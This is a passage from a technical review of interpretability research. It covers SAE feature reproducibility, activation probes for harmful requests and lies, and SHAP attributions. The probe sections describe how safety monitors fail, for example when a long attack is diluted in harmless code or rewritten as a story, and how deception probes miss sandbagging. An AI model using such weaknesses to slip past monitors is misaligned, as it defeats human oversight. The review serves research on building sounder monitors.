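The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score. Testing it on a list of years reveals the error at once.

Huang and colleagues set a demanding standard by counting any activation above zero, while the original score gave special weight to a neuron's strongest activations. An explanation could describe the strongest activations well and still fail their test. Such an explanation should come with a note that it covers only strong activations, since few users would guess this from a phrase like "days of the week".

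They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output. In one task, the model has to give the year after a given year. The researchers run the model on 2023, but replace the activations of the supposed year neurons with those from a run on 2000. If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Across tasks on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better than either. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this criterion accounted for 80% of the effect. So the model's neurons do carry these concepts, but the written explanations did poorly at identifying which neurons carry them.

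### What the features of a sparse autoencoder depend on

The data affect only the label of a neuron, but they may change an SAE's features themselves, because the SAE learns them from a model's activations on some text. The features may vary with the kind of text, the amount of it or the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. Two SAEs trained on different texts usually have different seeds too, so a researcher who doesn't know the effect of the seed may attribute to the text a difference that would have appeared anyway.

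Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated this effect. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or word pieces) in the same order and changing only the seed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

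By this definition, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. A TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of its largest activations, was less stable than an older type that penalises activations.

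A feature can have a good label and still not reappear in another SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to groups of characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the similarity between the two features was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the first feature could be found.

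Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but learned different features. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28% to 47%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned reproducible features.

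The share of features that count as matched depends heavily on the matching rule. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder vectors agreed on a partner in the reference for 67% of the features in the first SAE, but only 2% also reached the similarity threshold of 0.7. Some of the looser pairs had little in common. In one example from the other type of SAE, a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

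Ghosh and colleagues also changed which activations they kept. Random selection preserved the original distribution and generally gave better reconstruction. Choosing activations as far apart as possible favoured unusually large ones, whose average size was 29% above normal in the smallest sample. This method produced better scores for automatic labels in 79% of comparisons. An SAE can get more convincing labels because its training data are less typical of the model.

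More data may not make all the features converge. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the same features as one trained on all of it, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the training objective has a single best set of features. If it has several, the features are non-identifiable.

The evidence on the effect of the kind of text is weaker. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that text unfamiliar to the language model makes SAEs less reproducible. They trained two SAEs, with different seeds, on each of several text collections and measured how many features the two shared. On Pythia-2.8B, the shared fraction was 29% for text that the model had generated itself, 22% for two collections of instructions and 13% for a third, FLAN. On Pythia-1.4B, it was about 71% for every collection except FLAN, where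 it was 61%.

Self-generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web text. Cho and colleagues compared it with two web-based collections on five other models, and it never gave the highest shared fraction. They suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models know. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so small differences mean little. More importantly, both SAEs in a pair used the same text. The study therefore shows that the kind of text can affect how reproducible the features are, but it doesn't measure how many features would still appear after a switch from, say, web text to instructions.

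### Unstable features in a stable subspace

SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different individual features even if they consistently find the same underlying structure, because different sets of features can span the same subspace. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this explains much of the instability in SAEs.

They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with the same data and different seeds, and checked how often each feature reappeared, again requiring a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the matching rule is looser. It compares only the decoder vectors and allows several features to match the same one.

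The unstable features occupied a smaller region of the activation space than the stable ones. Their effective number of dimensions was about 59 to 65% of the full space, compared with 80 to 81% for stable features. The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE described the unstable features in the other SAEs nearly as well as those in the same SAE. This comparison matters because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variation on average.

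Gerasimov and colleagues simulated how this could happen, using artificial activations built from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 with nearly every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of axes describe a plane equally well. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues say it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

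Checking whether features are stable across seeds is also a useful check on their labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labels could still get high scores, but hardly any features were stable.

If the subspace account is right, claims about a group of features may hold under a new seed even when claims about individual features in it don't. This helps little if someone wants to monitor one particular feature, such as a supposed feature for deception. Gerasimov and colleagues find that unstable features matter less to the model. Removing them had much less effect on reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to allow for their lower activity. But these effects are averages over ordinary text, and unstable features were active on only 0.18% of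 tokens on average. Removing a feature that matters only for a rare kind of request could have a large effect on those requests and barely change the average.

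## Experiments that change the data: probes for truth, deception and harmful requests

Researchers fit a probe to a dataset but want it for a task, such as spotting harmful requests of any kind. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, repeats a warning from an earlier paper with Ravichander and Hovy that datasets are imperfect proxies for tasks. Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of four things:

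score = PERF(probe, model, model's training data, probing data)

At the time, few researchers had studied how the size and make-up of the probing data affect the score, and the controls in use dealt mostly with other problems. The usual shuffled-label check, for example, detects probes that memorise their examples but not probes that rely on a confounder. A "harm" probe that really detects commands passes this check because it scores well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones.

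Researchers have since varied the data for two kinds of probe meant for safety monitoring: probes for harmful requests and probes for lies.

### Harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes on seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe was a standard classifier that used the activations at a prompt's last token to label the prompt harmful or benign. The researchers first combined one harmful and one benign dataset, fitted the probes on four fifths of the prompts, and scored them on the rest. Accuracy was above 98% for every model. They then fitted probes on Alpaca, a set of benign instructions, plus one of two harmful datasets, and scored them on datasets not used in the fitting. Dolly contains only benign prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones.

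| Model | Harmful fitting data | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The last row has the highest scores that any probe reached on the two unseen harmful datasets. On a dataset with only harmful prompts, accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe flags. A probe that labels every prompt benign would therefore score 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. The results show that these probes, at the threshold they learned, would be useless for detecting new harmful prompts. The probes may still have some ability to rank harmful prompts above benign ones, since a downward shift in the scores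 of all the new prompts could also produce these results.

The wording of the datasets may explain much of the collapse. ForbiddenQuestions contains mostly questions, while Alpaca contains mostly instructions. A probe could separate them by treating instructions as benign, but it would then miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are also mostly instructions.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns of this sort and tested the idea in several ways. They began with a classifier that does not use a language model. It counts words and short word sequences and checks whether they are more typical of the harmful or the benign prompts. On familiar data its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore does not show whether a probe has found anything deeper than vocabulary, because a probe that relied on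 vocabulary and one that recognised harm perfectly could both score close to 100%.

To separate the two possibilities better, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on these cleaned prompts is the share that the probe labels benign, so a probe that responded to harm would score near 100%. For AdvBench prompts on Gemma-3-4B, accuracy fell from 99.0% on the original data to 24.4% on the cleaned prompts, which means that the probe still flagged about three quarters of them as harmful. Across all the models and datasets in this experiment, accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%.

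GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their phrasing but not their innocent content. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing probably caused most of the false alarms. The cleaning may also have contributed. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for replacements that sound like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and paraphrasing would tend to remove such oddities too. The experiment didn't test paraphrased harmful prompts, so it can't distinguish a probe that recognizes harmless content from one that classifies anything in unfamiliar wording as benign.

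Vocabulary also affected the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of benign prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference to the main results.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and the probes had failed to detect this. But the activations the probes used may not have contained this information, because they came from prompts without the safety question, and a model may compute the answer only when asked.

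### Probes that generalise better

Each of those probes was fitted on one harmful dataset and one benign one. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, fitting each probe on all but one dataset and scoring it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912 with this method, compared with 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both fitting and scoring. Across four models, leaving out whole datasets lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

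An AUROC of 0.912 is still high. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench without having seen any of it, while probes fitted on narrower data flagged at most 41.7% on the same language model. The more varied fitting data are the most likely reason, though the two studies also used different classifiers. But the same probe flagged only 42.8% of HarmBench, so a good average does not guarantee good results on a new dataset. Results also varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe detected 98.9% of a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, but on Qwen-3.5-2B it detected none.

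Dataset-specific shortcuts may explain the remaining gap. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset, and a classifier fitted to SAE features identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but the AUROC changed by only a tenth of a point. Other features apparently made up for the loss, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

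If models can identify harmful requests when prompted, one remedy is to prompt them to do so and fit the probe to the resulting activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it could not affect the reply. The researchers again held out whole datasets, this time from 13 benchmarks. On a scale of 100, the average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. On Llama, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91.

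They also varied the instruction to see which part helped. Asking the model to sort inputs into classes "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, helped about as much as the original instruction (3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma). On Llama, an irrelevant fact about the ocean or a request to read carefully made no difference on average. The benefit therefore came mostly from asking the model to classify, and mentioning malice added very little. Naming the real classes did, however, help the probe catch more attacks when false alarms were limited to 1%.

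David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, and their design could not support that claim. Leaving out a dataset shows whether a probe depends on the quirks of individual datasets, but it would not detect a confounder shared by all 13 benchmarks.

The most demanding tests are in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that Google DeepMind needed for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The fitting data included "hard negatives", harmless questions about security such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened, so a probe could not succeed by treating the whole topic of hacking as harmful. Fitting on very long prompts would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers fitted most of their probes on short prompts and checked whether they also worked on prompts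 of around 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe did not, for a reason that has nothing to do with confounders. It gives each token a score and averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

Suppose a 100-token prompt contains a 50-token attack whose tokens each score 4, while the other tokens score −1. The average is 1.5, and the probe raises an alarm. If someone pastes the same attack into 100,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average drops to almost −1, and the attack gets through. Taking the highest score in the prompt instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because a long prompt offers many more chances for some harmless token to score high. Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of failure:

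| Probe | Long prompts in fitting data | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | no | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | no | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | no | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens, with attention | no | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The probe in the last row performed nearly as well as the one fitted on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. The better design solved the problem of length, but not the others. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, even though its fitting data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and diverse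 fitting data. Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on this work.

### Lies told in character

It is less clear what probes for lies should detect. If a language model is told to play a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, its statement is false, but it has followed its instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as a lie. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, arguing that the falsehood can mislead users whatever the reason for it. Someone who thinks that acting isn't lying would label the same answers differently and might reach a different conclusion about the probes.

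The researchers gave three models 15 roles whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers used these responses to test eight earlier probes and a version of one of those probes adapted to chat.

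Most of the probes separated true from false answers fairly well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by recognising the prompt (perfect aliasing again). The researchers then placed both answers to each question under the same role-play prompt. For example, the prompt to play a conspiracy theorist was followed by the answer that the Moon landing was real in one version and that the government faked it in the other.

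This change removes the clue in the prompt, but it also reverses two other relationships. For a model playing a conspiracy theorist, the false answer is the likelier one, and it is also the one that follows instructions. A probe that had learned to associate truth with likely or obedient answers would now rank the answers backwards. To examine such possibilities one at a time, von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets in which truth conflicts with a suspected confounder:

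- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, it gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether Nora's answer will reflect this.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which obeys it.

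The table shows AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by the contrast in its fitting data.

| Contrast in the fitting data | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in short stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
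| The same facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions where the true answer disobeys | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the dataset for the compliance column, every true answer disobeys and every false one obeys, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.032 for truth has one of 0.968 for obedience. All the earlier probes scored below 0.5 for truth except one, which the original researchers had built from a single pair of yes/no replies. That probe scored 0.956 on this dataset but only 0.196 on the role-play answers under their separate prompts.

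The probes may have failed because half of the answers stood in a context where the model would not have produced them. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the assistant prompt, which also puts one answer of each pair out of place. The average AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.798, and that of the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991, so the misplaced answers were not the main problem. Under the assistant prompt, the true answer is again the likely one and the one that follows the prompt, so the confounders help the probe.

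The last row of the table shows the researchers' own probe. They trained it on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and on questions, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, that followed an instruction always to answer "No". The data include both possible replies, labelled by whether they are factually correct, so the probe cannot use obedience as a proxy for truth. In another test, adding such questions without a new topic raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score under the role-play prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. The researchers point out that the perfect compliance score is partly built in, because they designed the training data to remove that confounder. The improvement on the role-play answers is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play.

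On Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the new probe's average was at least 0.900 in both role-play conditions. None of the earlier probes reached this level on all three models. The new probe still scored lower in some cases, such as 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter on Gemma 3 under the shared prompt.

One result on Gemma 4 does not fit the explanation. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confounder datasets, so none of the suspected confounders seemed to affect it, yet it scored 0.171 under the shared role-play prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that they have not found all the confounders. One candidate is the follow-up question itself, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist may well answer "Did you lie?" in character, and the probe uses the activations at that answer.

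Their tests cover single questions and roles that the system prompt assigns. A model that drifts into a role over a long conversation might behave differently.

### The instruction pair is part of the data

Many deception probes learn to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be deceptive. To build one, the researcher tells the model to pretend to be honest and inserts a statement as the model's reply, then repeats this with the same statement and an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the instruction pair, the set of factual statements, the layer and the tokens used, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

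| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters far more than the training data, but they use "training data" to mean only the factual statements. The instructions in the prompt are also part of every input that the probe learns from, and they determine its label. The instructions explain about 70% of the variation, so the table suggests that the choice of data matters a lot for deception probes. Exchanging one set of facts for another changes little, which is expected because the same statements appear on both sides of the contrast that the instructions define. The researchers also dropped the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe would not see whether "The blue whale is the…"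 ends in a truth or a falsehood.

The exact percentages also depend on which options the researchers tested for each factor. A factor explains more variation if its options differ more, and the factual datasets were all lists of true and false statements, though they varied in topic and sentence structure. The researchers calculated the AUROCs for this comparison on only 150 examples, held out from three deception datasets.

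Because the instructions matter so much, Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the usual honest/deceptive pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset in which models are pressured to deny things they know, where the probe from the usual pair scored 0.374 and the probe from the pair about pressure scored 0.697.

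The figure of 0.797 overstates the method's performance because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the same dataset, and the best of 16 will look good partly by luck. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 by chance. Specialised probes seem to pick up something specific, but knowing the kind of deception in advance is only a moderately good guide to which probe will work.

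The researchers conclude that deception takes different forms, and that organisations should build probes for the forms they worry about most. Other researchers have drawn a different conclusion from similar failures.

### One direction or several?

A probe for one kind of lie may miss another kind for two broad reasons. The model may represent the two kinds separately, so that "deception" names several properties, and detecting them would take several probes or a combined one. Or the model may represent something general that the probe missed because a shortcut worked on the data used to fit it, in which case better data would fix the problem.

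Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both explanations are partly right. They fitted probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe fitted on any one of these worked well on the others, but none did much better than chance on two further datasets. In one, the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects. But a probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

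Ying and colleagues infer that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that a general direction is missing, since a fit on narrow data may not find it. This is sound, and it undermines a common argument that models represent different kinds of truth separately. But the joint probe's success doesn't prove that the model has a shared property, because the probe may be combining separate ones. Suppose that honesty about facts changes only neuron 1 and honesty towards an opinionated user changes only neuron 2. A probe that adds the two neurons is a single direction and will detect both kinds of honesty, even though the model has no general representation of honesty. If a third kind changes only neuron 3, the probe will miss it. To tell a shared property from a sum of separate ones, researchers need to test the joint probe on a kind of lie it wasn't fitted on.

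In the dataset about pretending to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because they violate the user's expectation. Under the definition that von Klinski and colleagues use, the false statements would be the lies. Here, at least, "lie" refers to two different properties, whatever the model represents.

Further experiments support the view that both general and specific truth directions exist. Ying and colleagues found several directions that worked across all the datasets and removed them from the activations one after another. They then fitted new probes on single datasets. These probes still worked on their own data but performed near chance on the other datasets, so the activations still contained information specific to each kind of truth.

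The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's behaviour by pushing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along each one while the model processed right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Pushing along the specific directions slightly favoured the right answers on average, while pushing along the general one slightly favoured the wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use it. Because the test involved only factual questions, it favoured directions that came from factual data.

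Their work also clarifies how to compare two probes. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted only roughly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A version that takes account of how the activations vary in the test data predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. In the earlier example, two probes each read a different one of two neurons that always rise and fall together. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If both neurons have a variance of 1, every entry of Σ is 1 and the adjusted similarity is 1, which is correct for those data because the probes' scores also rise and fall together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores, which helps explain its success and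 means that the similarity of two probes changes with the inputs. Since one of the probes comes from labelled examples of the new kind of lie, the measure is better at explaining a failure to transfer than at predicting one.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide the most direct evidence that fitting a probe can miss an available direction. They fitted a probe on role-play stories, using Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denies insider trading under questioning, 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose.

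They then restricted the probe to a few of the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most (the principal components), searching for a subset that would transfer. The probe's weights were still fitted only on the role-play stories. With about 15 components it reached roughly 0.93 on the insider-trading reports, and with about 14 it reached 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes fitted directly on those datasets. The role-play data had contained enough information to fit a probe that transferred, but the unrestricted fit had put its weight on components that did not transfer.

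The search used labelled examples from each target dataset and chose a different subset of components for each. Only five components appeared in more than one of the three subsets. The results therefore show that role-play data can support a good probe for each target, but not that a probe based on one general direction would work for all of them.

Someone who monitors for an unfamiliar kind of deception has no labelled examples to guide such a search. Yoo and Skapars tried to do without them. They had a language model describe each component from the role-play texts that activated it most and least, then judge whether the contrast sounded general. Keeping the 19 components with the best ratings closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports, raising the AUROC to 0.881. On sandbagging, the dataset least like the role-play stories, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

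## Experiments that change the data: attributions and their reference inputs

Attributions depend on reference data, which the researcher has to choose. They can therefore share the problems that affect probes, even though they need no labelled examples and each one explains a single output.

### How SHAP fills in absent features

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. For every smaller team that a player could join, one works out how much the player would add to its winnings, and then takes a weighted average. In SHAP, the players are the features of an input and the winnings are the model's output. The attribution of feature i is

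φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features (often called a coalition) that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fractions are weights that sum to 1. If we add the features one at a time in random order, each fraction is the chance that we add exactly the features in S before i.

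SHAP fills in the absent features with values from a set of reference inputs and averages the results:

v(S) = average of f(features in S from x, the rest from z) over the reference inputs z

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that the attribution computed with many reference inputs is the average of the attributions computed with each one alone.

In a linear model, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present. The formula then reduces to

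φ_i = w_i × (x_i − mean of feature i in the reference data)

Suppose a moderation system gives each post a score of 0.5 × slur + 0.3 × identity term, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The post "My mosque is holding a bake sale" contains an identity term and no slur, so it scores 0.3. If 2% of the reference posts contain identity terms, the term's attribution is 0.3 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.294. If 90% do, the attribution for the same post and model is 0.3 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.03. Someone who sees only 0.03 may conclude that identity terms hardly matter, although adding one to a post that has none raises its score by 0.3.

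The attributions always add up to the difference between the post's score and the average reference score. If 1% of posts in each reference set contain slurs, the averages are 0.011 and 0.275. SHAP therefore divides 0.289 among the features with the first set and 0.025 with the second.

### Filling in features separately or together

SHAP usually fills in missing features without regard to the ones present, which can produce impossible inputs. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant aged 35. The data also record life stage, which depends entirely on age. If SHAP keeps the applicant's age but takes the life stage from a 63-year-old, the model scores a 35-year-old marked "older". KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that treats the model as a black box, ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. When the researchers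 allowed only life stages that matched the age, the attribution for life stage fell to zero and age ranked first. They used every reference row and every coalition, so sampling noise cannot explain the change.

Conditional filling avoids such inputs by drawing the missing features from reference inputs that share the features already present. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, the two ways of filling agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that 10% of reference posts contain a slur, 10% contain an identity term, and half of the posts with an identity term also contain a slur. Separate filling gives the identity term 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Under conditional filling, the calculation has two parts:

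- With nothing else known, learning that the post has an identity term raises the expected score from 0.08 to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, an increase of 0.47.
- If it is already known that the post has no slur, the identity term raises the expected score from 0.017 to 0.3, an increase of 0.283.

The average is about 0.38, which is more than the identity term's weight in the model. The identity term gets credit for part of the slur's weight because the two often occur together. This number would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it may be useful to someone who wants to know what an identity term indicates about a post's score.

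Herren and colleagues compared four kinds of reference data by using each to explain the output of the model −2X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 0.5X₃ for the input (1, 1, 1).

| Reference data | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features with mean 0 | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated features with mean 0, filled conditionally | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Independent features centred on the input itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
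| A single input, (0, 0, 0) | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The first, third and last rows match the short formula. In the third row, every difference is zero because the reference mean equals the input. In the second row, X₂'s attribution drops to zero because X₂ is strongly correlated with X₁, which has a negative weight.

The first and last rows agree only because the model is linear. When Herren and colleagues included the term 0.125X₃² in another model, X₃ received an attribution of 0.12 with the single reference input but 0.00 with the independent features. The average of X₃ was 0 in both cases, but the average of X₃² was 0 for the single input and 1 for the independent features. Two reference sets with the same means can therefore give different attributions when the model is non-linear. Herren and colleagues conclude that one cannot choose which Shapley values to use on statistical grounds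 alone, because the reference distribution is part of the definition of what SHAP estimates.

### New samples of the same reference data

Even researchers who agree on a reference distribution usually use only a sample from it, often 100 rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations change with a new sample. They trained five types of model and used four datasets, German Credit (988 people), Diabetes (392), ACS Income (45,960) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000). They explained each prediction five times, with 100 new reference rows each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per prediction.

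For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the three most important features differed in 24% of the comparisons on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The single most important feature differed in 4% to 6% of comparisons on the two small datasets, but in 43% on Give Me Some Credit.

For one German Credit applicant, whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, two of the five runs had no top three features in common. The top three were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the other. This was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features were each among the top three in at least four of the five runs.

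The attributions changed little, but feature rankings can still change a lot because several features often have nearly equal attributions. For the applicant above, the median attributions of the top four features ranged only from 0.038 to 0.055.

The researchers also retrained the models with new random seeds, to see whether the model or the explanation method caused more of the disagreement. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than repeating the explanation with new reference rows did, but on the two large ones it changed them less.

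Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all of this second kind of disagreement to the reference rows, because KernelSHAP may also sample coalitions. Sampling matters most for German Credit, whose 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP could try at most 1,024. The neural networks' top three features there differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons even when every run used all the training data as reference rows. The other datasets have at most ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to try every coalition, so the reference rows are probably the main source of disagreement for them. On Diabetes, the disagreement disappeared when every run used all the training data.

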